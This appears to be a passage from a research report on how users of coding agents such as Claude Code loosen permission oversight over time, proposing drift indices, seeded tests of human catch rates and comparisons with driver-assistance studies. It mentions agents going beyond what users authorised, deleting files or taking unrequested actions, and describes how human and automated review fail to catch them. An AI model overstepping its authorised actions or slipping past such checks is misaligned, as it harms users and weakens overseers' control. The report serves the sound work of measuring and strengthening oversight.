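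A cohort's rate can rise because its members loosen control as they gain experience (a tenure effect) or because something, such as a new model, affects everyone on the same date (a calendar effect). Cohorts may also differ from the start because different people signed up (a cohort effect). These effects can't be fully separated, because the calendar month always equals the sign-up month plus the months of use.

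For example, suppose every user starts at 20% and rises by two points a month. Perhaps each month of experience adds two points. Or perhaps each calendar month adds two points for everyone, while each new cohort is naturally two points more cautious than the one before it. Both explanations predict the same rate for every cohort in every month:

20 + 2 × months of use = 20 + 2 × calendar month − 2 × sign-up month

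More data would not show which explanation is right, but under either one, the same people loosen their oversight by two points a month. An analyst can therefore measure how much autonomy drift has occurred but cannot tell how much of it came from growing familiarity.

Sudden changes are easier to explain than steady ones. A jump in every cohort in the same week suggests that something happened that week, while a change in slope in each cohort's fifth month suggests an effect of experience. To separate steady trends, the analyst has to assume, for instance, that successive cohorts are alike, or the product's maker has to run an experiment, such as giving randomly chosen users a different default.

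### People who quit, harder tasks, better models and sandboxes

Even a fixed cohort's average can change when people leave. Suppose 60 users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and 40 auto-approve 50%, for an average of 26%. If half of the cautious users quit, the average rises to about 33%, although nobody has changed their habits. Comparing only people who were active in both months removes this error.

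Some bias remains because people may quit for reasons connected with the agent's mistakes. In a user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made errors. A user who quits after the agent deletes a folder has taken away all of its autonomy, but drops out of the data instead of being counted as tightening control. Users who turn off telemetry also drop out. The analyst should therefore publish how many people left and how loose their settings were in their last month of data.

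People also give agents different work over time. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic, and the estimated value of the average session, based on freelance job postings, rose by 27%. A shift in tasks can by itself reduce measured supervision. In Anthropic's API data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If highly complex tasks grew from 20% to 40% of a customer's actions and the rest stayed simple, human involvement would fall from 83% to 79%, even if people supervised each kind of task as before.

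Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing similar sessions, which can change the results substantially. In Anthropic's data, the agent took twelve actions per user message for experts and five for novices, or roughly 24% more for each of the four steps from novice to expert. When Anthropic compared similar sessions, the difference fell to 9% per step, so most of the raw gap reflected other factors.

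But adjusting for tasks can also hide part of the danger. A developer who moves from test scripts to production deployments may keep the same approval habits even though her work now needs far more oversight. Reports should show the task mix next to the adjusted rate.

People have good reason to loosen control as models become more reliable. The resulting drift is real, but it may not widen the oversight gap. Anthropic goes further and argues that its models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Even if the conclusion holds on average, it doesn't show which permissions are safe to grant.

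An analyst can estimate how much of the drift follows a new model by recording the model used in each session and comparing people who received the new model early with people who received it later. This works best when the maker releases the model to users in randomly ordered batches, since people who rush to upgrade probably differ from people who wait. Permissions can also outlast the model that justified them, because an allow-rule saved while using a strong model still applies when the user switches to a cheaper, weaker one.

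Sandboxes can make prompts unnecessary, and Anthropic describes them as the safer alternative to bypass mode for people tired of approving actions. Recording whether the sandbox is on is useful but not enough, because by default Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow-rule or bypass mode can approve the retry without a prompt, unless the user has turned on a stricter setting. A better measure is the number of commands that ran outside the sandbox without a person's approval. When an employer turns on detailed logging, the logs include a field for commands that disable the sandbox.

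### How the August 2026 default change broke the series

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its version of automated review, the default for new Claude Code sessions in place of Manual mode. Many users stopped seeing most permission prompts without choosing to. User-granted autonomy depends on users' choices, so this change was not autonomy drift, but it would look like a very large drift in a chart of prompts per action.

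Users could choose auto mode before the new default took effect. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to the company, auto mode reached the individual Pro plan in May and customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services in June. By 10 July, it was available to all Claude Code users. On 14 August, Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*, a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac, that the new default had taken effect.

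The August change covered new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people paying through the API still had to opt in. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), users who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and defaults managed by an organisation stayed in place.

The date of the break also depends on each user's software. Anthropic lists version 2.1.228 as the first to start in auto mode on macOS and Linux, and 2.1.233 on Windows. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except that sessions in organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. An analyst therefore needs the version, platform and plan for each session. Anthropic added the plan and seat type to Claude Code's exported records only on 3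 November, nearly three months after the switch.

The switch to auto mode also suspended users' broadest allow-rules, which Claude Code restores when the user leaves that mode. Narrow rules still apply, and the settings file doesn't change. In bypass mode, allow-rules have no effect because actions run whether or not an allow-rule covers them. The same file can therefore give three levels of control, depending on the mode, so an indicator should count the rules in force separately from the rules stored.

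Settings files still list Manual mode as "default", although it is no longer the default. An analyst who takes the word literally would count a user who deliberately returned to approving actions by hand as one who had made no choice.

The table shows which measures remained comparable for users who moved to auto mode.

| Measure | Effect of the new default | Comparable before and after? |
|---|---|---|
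| Sessions that start in bypass mode | Same definition, but people who dislike prompts have another option | Yes |
| Stored allow-rules | Existing rules remain, but users see fewer prompts from which to save a new one | Existing rules only |
| Connected services and credentials | None | Yes |
| Plans rejected by the user | Users still review a plan before leaving plan mode | Yes, for people who use plan mode |
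| Prompt share | The reviewing model handles most actions that used to trigger a prompt | No |
| Approval rate and decision time | Users see fewer prompts, for different kinds of action | No |
| Time without a human turn, and interruptions per turn | Auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking questions, so turns can run longer | No |

The rate at which users reject an agent's plans deserves more attention than it gets. In plan mode, the agent proposes a whole piece of work before editing anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, so the plan rejection rate has much more room to fall if people stop reading. But users may reject a plan because they want something else, so a fall could also mean that the plans have improved.

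For the measures that broke, the analyst should start a new series instead of joining the old and new figures. Because the plans switched defaults at different times, the analyst can still estimate the size of the break. Suppose, using invented figures, that the prompt share fell from 18% to 3% on the Team plan around 14 August, but only from 18% to 16% on the Enterprise plan, where Manual mode was still the default. The new default would account for about 13 points of the Team plan's 15-point drop. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because large companies often impose their own rules.

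After the switch, users' most informative choices are departures from the default. Moving from auto mode to bypass mode loosens control, while moving to Manual mode means the user approves actions again. Elastic's *claude code*, a guide to importing these logs, describes an entry that records the old mode, the new mode and what triggered the change. But counting these entries could exaggerate the use of bypass mode. Users cycle through modes with a key combination, and those who have enabled both optional modes pass through bypass mode on the way to auto mode. The analyst should count only modes in which the agent took at least one action.

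Ordinary updates can cause smaller breaks. On 3 November, Anthropic made Claude Code ask before sending a user's account email address to the network. On 9 November, it replaced that check with a narrower one that refuses certain commands without asking. The number of prompts could have risen and fallen within a week even if users did nothing differently. A product's maker could detect such effects by running the same few hundred scripted actions through each new version with identical settings and counting the prompts.

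### A drift index weighted by possible damage

A drift index should weight each permission by what it exposes and whether anyone can undo the effects. In a simple count, permission to edit a scratch file counts the same as permission to delete a customer database. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* offers a precedent by scoring an agent's code on both its impact and the oversight it allows.

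The index gives each user an exposure score:

exposure score = sum of (weight of an action × share of the agent's working time in which it can take that action without a person's approval)

The weights can use a scale Anthropic developed to grade harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It assigns 0 to a fully reversible change inside the local workspace, 7 to damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to irreversible harm across a company, such as leaking its entire source code. The weights of 2, 4 and 6 below are illustrative.

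| Action | What it exposes | Can anyone undo it? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change scratch files in the workspace | Temporary work | Yes, fully | 0 |
| Delete the user's other files | One person's computer | Often, from a backup | 2 |
| Rewrite a shared code repository's history | A team's work | Usually, from colleagues' copies | 4 |
| Send messages to customers | People outside the company | No | 6 |
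| Delete production data | A live service | Sometimes, with losses | 7 |
| Send the company's source code outside | The whole company | No | 10 |

The fictional developer scores 0 in her first month, when she approves each of these actions herself. If she later runs the agent only in bypass mode on her own laptop, her score rises to 16 because it can delete her files, rewrite the team's repository and send code outside. Connecting her email and the cloud account adds 13 more. If she instead used bypass mode in a sealed container with no internet access or credentials, she would still score 0.

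Using working time also makes permissions of different lengths comparable. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that a new session in Claude Cowork starts without the permissions granted in earlier sessions, while reopening an old session restores them. Claude Code's allow-rules for shell commands stay until someone deletes them, so a permission granted with one click can last anywhere from an afternoon to several years.

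An employer or a product's maker could compute the index each month as follows:

1. Fix the list of actions and their weights before looking at the data. Have at least two people assign the weights independently, and publish their disagreements.
2. For each user, work out which actions the agent could take without approval, from the permission mode, the allow-rules in force, the sandbox and the powers of each credential.
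3. Keep two scores, one for actions that run with no check and one for actions that only an automated reviewer checks. A single total would hide a move from bypass mode to auto mode.
4. Take the users who were active both this month and last month, and average the changes in their scores. Add up these monthly averages to get the long-run trend, and show it by sign-up cohort.
5. Set aside changes made by the product, such as a new default, and report them separately. Count what users do afterwards as drift.
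6. When a new kind of tool appears, calculate one month's scores with both the old and the new list, so that adding the tool doesn't look like a sudden loosening.

The index shouldn't be adjusted downward because models have improved. Model error rates belong in a separate series, because a combined figure could stay level if error rates fell while agents gained access to much more valuable systems.

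Simply adding the weights can understate the most severe risks. Permissions to delete personal files, rewrite the repository and send messages add up to 12, more than the 10 for leaking all the company's code, although most companies would fear the leak more. The analyst should therefore report the index alongside the share of users whose agents can take any action weighted 7 or above without a person's approval. The analyst should also recalculate the index with steeper weights, for instance by doubling the weight for each point on the scale. If the trend changes direction, it is too sensitive to the choice of weights to use as a warning.

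## Checking whether looser permissions mean less oversight

The fictional developer's exposure score rose to 16 when she began running Claude Code in bypass mode on her laptop. The score measures what her agent can do without approval, but not whether she would notice a mistake. She may have stopped paying attention, or she may now watch the agent work instead of approving each step, which could be better supervision than clicking through prompts.

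Anthropic's usage study found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more sessions and also interrupt more turns. Its researchers favour the monitoring explanation, in which new users check actions beforehand and so rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if heavier use looks safe, though that doesn't make the explanation wrong.

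Both explanations fit the same settings data, but they imply different outcomes when the agent attempts something harmful. Users would probably still stop most harmful actions in time if they had moved to monitoring, but not if they had lost interest.

### What rising interruptions can show

Interruptions nearly doubled, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, but more than 90% of turns still ran without one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarized the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

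The rise in interruptions suggests that users haven't simply walked away, since they couldn't interrupt if they had. But it could have other causes. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Users who turn off prompts also lose the chance to refuse an action, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals. Suppose a new user sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them, Anthropic's reported average. Over 100 turns, she refuses nine actions and interrupts five turns, for a total of 14 corrections. An experienced user in bypass mode who interrupts nine of 100 turns makes only nine corrections. The experienced user interrupts 80% more often but makes about a third fewer corrections.

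Longer turns can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's later study, the agent took about five actions per message for novices at a task and twelve for experts. If turn length differed as much between new and experienced users, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users who interrupted 9% would interrupt 0.75 times.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. In Anthropic's data, the five most common reasons account for 68% of interruptions. None of them is stopping a dangerous action, although some of the "corrections" may have stopped one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. About 65% had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had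 changed more than they requested. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings, so some difference is expected. But 57% of the developers also said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which suggests that much of this watching is meant to get the right result.

Users' responses to plans fit this pattern. Anthropic reports that users turn down 39% of the agent's plans, so they are clearly still thinking about the work, even though they refuse only 3% of permission requests.

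Monitoring also catches visible errors more reliably than silent ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent while recording their gaze, heart activity and use of the interface. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many checked the code, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. A user who interrupts whenever something looks broken could therefore have an interruption rate that suggests good oversight and still miss the deletion of a backup that nobody needs until next month.

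Some actions are also too fast for a person watching to stop. A command that deletes a folder can finish in under a second, before anyone could read it and press a key. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that timely intervention depends on three other conditions: knowing what the agent can and can't do, seeing what it does, and having meaningful control over it. Being able to pause the agent doesn't help users who can't tell when to do it. The share of attempted harmful actions that users stopped before the damage was done would be a better measure than the interruption rate.

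### Whether the checking has moved elsewhere

Developers might also check the agent's work at another stage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing step-by-step supervision moves verification rather than removing it, because people still have to set the agent's limits beforehand, and validate the result and repair unintended effects afterwards. If developers did these checks, a fall in approvals would exaggerate the loss of oversight.

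Wu and colleagues found some of this displaced checking. About half of the developers restricted their agents' access, and half required additional human review for high-risk changes. But only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Code review can't replace those logs and audits, because an agent may read a password file or send data to an outside service without leaving any trace in the code.

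Developers who reviewed code carefully were not noticeably more careful about the agent's actions either. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed all or most of the agent's code, 61% often let at least one kind of action run without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

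Wu and colleagues also checked whether developers who grant more autonomy compensate with more safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 development activities with the use of various safeguards and found no significant link in any of 110 comparisons. Developers who granted more autonomy instead tended to approve actions less carefully.

This evidence counts against Anthropic's explanation but does not refute it. The developers reported their own habits at one point in time. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues do not establish whether people who watch and interrupt also pay less attention to prompts. If so, these people could approve prompts carelessly and still monitor the agent well.

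### When loosening control is appropriate

In the standard work *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little do work it could do well. Loosening control is therefore appropriate when reliability has risen as much as trust.

In the harm formula from the start of the report, if the number of actions and the loss per error stay constant, harm depends on the error rate multiplied by the share of errors missed. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful errors a month and the developer misses 20% of them, so two get through. If a new model makes only five, she can miss 40% without any increase in harm. If she relaxes and misses 80%, four get through, twice as many as before, even though the model is better.

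Users can't tell from experience alone how far to trust an agent to avoid rare dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who has seen 50 actions has a 95% chance of having seen only safe ones. She would need to see about 3,000 safe actions in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Yet Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that 31.8% of 107 surveyed software practitioners paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. A few successes may justify trusting the agent to write a test, but they are almost no evidence about whether it will one day delete the wrong database.

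Lee and See add that trust should distinguish between a system's functions, since an agent may deserve it for one job but not another. People do this to some extent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that average differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the autonomy developers granted, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and may include individual developers adjusting to the task. The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems, where caution should be greatest, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action.

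### Why the approval rate hardly moves

A company would struggle to detect inattention from a rising approval rate because dangerous prompts are too rare to change the rate much. The table assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that users approve every safe one. It compares users who catch every dangerous command with users who catch 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

| Per million prompts | Users catch 100% | Users catch 13.6% |
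|---|---|---|
| Safe commands approved | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Dangerous commands approved | 0 | 864 |
| Approval rate | 99.90% | 99.99% |

Almost all the protection has gone, but the approval rate has risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Real users also refuse some safe commands, which lowers both approval rates but leaves the difference the same.

If users approve about 97% of prompts and each decision is independent, an analyst would need roughly 600,000 prompts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A large company could collect that many. But an update that removed a few routine prompts, or a model that proposed slightly better commands, could easily change the approval rate by more than that.

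### What people catch when a command is dangerous

Researchers studied a similar problem with security warnings before coding agents existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. This suggests that users don't ignore every warning, and that their response depends heavily on the warning's design and type.

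People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which is called habituation. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to repeated warnings over a working week. Attention declined, but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people heeded the warnings less over time, although the decline was smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

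Anthropic published the most direct test with coding agents in August 2026, in the article announcing that automated review would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

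The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at about that rate, by the end of a long session they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

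The testers had no project or data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was random, and people who rush may reach their fiftieth prompt more often. The decline also covers a single session, so it can't show that people become less careful over months of use, especially since Vance and colleagues observed overnight recovery.

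The experiment also tests only half of the disagreement about experienced users. It measures whether people catch dangerous commands at the prompt, but the commands never ran, so nobody could notice their effects and interrupt. The result is strong evidence that permission prompts often provide little protection, so a user who turns them off may lose less oversight than you would expect from the settings. It doesn't provide evidence that these users watch the agent more closely.

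Surveys can show changes over a longer period, but they rely on people's memories. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 107 practitioners, 33.6% of whom said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because people tend to describe their own habits favourably. One interviewee recalled worrying about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Nearly half of the practitioners, 47.7%, said they read requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, although the two studies involved different people.

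Oversight can fail because prompts are poor as well as because users are inattentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fell into both groups). Even an attentive user may be unable to judge such a prompt.

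Showing fewer prompts might leave people more attention for the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a limited budget and argues that a system which asks about more actions can be less safe. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% once they are tired from many prompts, as in Anthropic's figures, they need to see more than three times as many dangerous commands when tired to catch the same number.

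Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In the experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group allowed or refused each action individually. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

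| Method | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own decision on each action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Review by a model, which referred some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules failed mainly because people seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower under the rules than when people decided on each action. The difference between the rules and the model's review was less certain.

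Yan's simulation put nobody's money or data at risk, and some of the unrequested actions were probably welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided on each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Participants reported high control under all three methods. This finding and the overconfidence that Dissanayake and colleagues observed are together a good reason not to measure oversight by asking users whether they feel in control.

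### How to run a seeded test

A seeded test is a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, planted to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags. Unlike the approval rate, seeded tests measure the catch rate directly, and they need little data. About 100 planted prompts in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%.

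The main safety rule, taken from Anthropic's experiment, is to change only the text the person sees. The product should not connect the planted prompt to any command, so that approving and refusing it have the same effect. It should also never pass the planted text to the agent, which might act on it. As soon as the user answers, the product should explain the test and then show the real prompt that the planted one replaced. Otherwise, a click on the planted prompt could approve a real action the user has never seen.

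An employer should tell staff beforehand that planted prompts will appear, though not when, and should promise not to use the results to judge individuals. One prompt per person per month gives each person twelve results a year, which is too few to rank anyone, but across 200 developers it gives a monthly catch rate accurate to within about five percentage points. The security team also needs to know the schedule, because a developer who catches a planted command may report it as an attack. Nobody should run a test during an outage or a live deployment, when a false alarm could cause harm.

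The planted command should be plainly dangerous, because a disguised one would test technical knowledge rather than attention. The test should also include some unusual but safe commands, because a person who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The refusal rate for dangerous commands minus the rate for safe ones shows how well people tell them apart.

Planted prompts must stay rare, because frequent ones would make users more alert than they normally are and the results would overstate their oversight. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching simulated baggage images missed far more targets when targets were uncommon. Planted prompts should also appear at random points in a session, with results reported separately for early and late prompts.

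People in bypass mode see no prompts, so this test can't measure their oversight. Leaving them out would make oversight appear to improve whenever careless users turned prompts off. Counting them as catching nothing would assume that they never monitor the agent, which is the point in dispute. An employer could instead ask them to supervise a scripted agent in an isolated copy of a project, with no internet access or real credentials. The script would begin a clearly harmful but simulated action, and the employer would record whether the user stopped it before the damage would have occurred. If experienced users did this as well as careful reviewers catch dangerous prompts, that would be good evidence for Anthropic's explanation. None of the studies described here has tested this.

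### Whether automated review counts as oversight

Seeded tests can compare people with an automated reviewer, but a high score isn't enough to decide whether the reviewer provides oversight. The argument for counting it as oversight is based on its results. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only six that the reviewer allowed. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved 46% of them. The people were the weaker part of that system, although the model also referred three actions that the task required.

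Automated reviewers also leave people with little to review. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats with automated review. If the reviewer is good, users can focus on those few cases.

The case against counting a second model's review as oversight is that oversight, as Chan and colleagues define it, requires a person who understands the process. A second model can block a bad command without anyone understanding what the agent is doing. The user may also lose the knowledge needed to step in when the reviewer fails. And a flaw in a widely used reviewer affects all its users at once, while an inattentive developer mainly endangers her own systems.

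When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says the reviewer is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

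An inattentive person cannot make up for these failures either. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. Adding the testers to the reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An indicator can count the errors that automated review prevents without treating that review as human understanding. In Chan and colleagues' terms, a good automated reviewer lowers oversight demand because it leaves fewer dangerous actions for a person to catch. It adds to the oversight achieved only if someone examines a sample of its decisions, including the actions it allowed, and can change its rules.

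How much a user gains or loses by switching to automated review depends on how well she reviewed before. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the experiment, the testers would let through 864 and the automated reviewer 110. A careful developer who caught 95% would let through 50, so switching would more than double the number missed. On these figures, switching reduces misses only for people who catch less than 89%. An employer should keep human approval on projects where developers catch more than that, but it doesn't know which projects those are if it has never run a seeded test.

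## What driver-assistance research measured, and what regulators did with it

The experiments on coding agents described so far each observed people for a single session. Road-safety researchers have filmed the same drivers for weeks as they used partial driving automation, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. These drivers are much like people supervising an agent. The system usually works, the person remains responsible, and each uneventful trip gives them less reason to pay attention.

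American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which carried out the main driver-assistance studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Insurers pay for crashes, so they benefit when researchers find dangerous habits early. Most of the agent data, by contrast, comes from companies that sell agents.

### How researchers measure a driver's attention

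In the main studies, volunteers borrowed a car fitted with cameras and used it as their own for a month. Trained staff then went through the video and recorded what each driver was doing. Across this research, the common measures are:

- Hands off the wheel: the share of time with neither hand on the steering wheel.
- Glances away from the road: the share of time spent looking elsewhere, and the length of each glance.
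- Secondary tasks: activities other than driving, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.
- Attention reminders: alerts that the car gives when its sensors suggest the driver has stopped paying attention. If the driver doesn't respond, the alerts escalate, usually by adding sounds. Some cars finally slow down and lock the driver out of the system.
- Response time: the seconds between a reminder or a hazard and the driver's reaction.

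A driver can hold the wheel and face the road while thinking about something else. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. Still, video of a driver's hands and eyes is much better evidence of attention than an agent's log, which shows only that someone approved a prompt.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

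Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed ten volunteers in a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

The first public account, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), reported that drivers were over twice as likely to disengage after a month with the system. The institute later found errors in how staff had coded the video. It recoded all the Volvo footage, corrected the figure to more than three times, and reported that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

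The 17-fold increase started from a very low base. In a follow-up that included these ten drivers, the share of Pilot Assist driving time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

For that follow-up, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 drivers in three groups. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two. "Distracted" means doing a secondary task that needs the eyes and hands.

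| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted without assistance | Both hands off with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

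In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist on more than tripled over the month. These drivers were at first less distracted with the system on than with it off, but by the end they were more distracted with it on. Their distraction during unassisted driving changed much less, so getting used to the car is unlikely to explain the rise.

However, these figures are based on very little driving. In the second half of the month, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours. A quarter of that is about nine minutes, and the drivers spent nearly all of it on things like eating and grooming. Their use of phones and screens fell. In group A, the rise in overall distraction was not statistically significant, although the rise in hands-off driving was.

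Some of the apparent drift may also come from drivers dropping out. Reagan and colleagues suspect that a few tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it. Their departure would raise average distraction among the remaining drivers, just as an agent's figures shift when cautious users quit.

Group C did not drift, because its drivers were already distracted for almost a third of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. They drove more on highways, had newer software, and had received training that emphasised the system's benefits, so the study doesn't show what caused the early distraction. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead drivers to become distracted sooner.

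Group C also accounted for more than 80% of the hours with Pilot Assist. An index that tracked only change would have rated these drivers the safest of the three groups, although they were the most distracted. This is another reason to report users' starting level of autonomy alongside the change.

### How Tesla drivers learned the reminders

Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car checked their attention with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car flashed a blue light and displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

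The drivers received 3,858 reminders, and 98% ended at the first, silent stage. They usually stopped a reminder by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases they did so with a knee or another body part. The table shows how the drivers changed over the month. The last three rows cover only the silent reminders and the ten seconds before and after each.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
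| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminder periods that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Time with both hands off | | Up 33 percentage points |
| Time looking away from the road and the car's display | | Up 9 percentage points |
| Time on activities unrelated to driving | | Up 9 percentage points |

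A safety manager who tracked only escalated warnings would have reported a 64% improvement. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the timing of the reminders and used the time between them for other activities. The drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner once a reminder ended.

Silent reminders rose 26% from the first week to the fourth, but that figure understated the change in drivers' behavior. In the first week, about four in five reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, fewer than half did. Based on those shares, reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel more than tripled, from roughly 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles.

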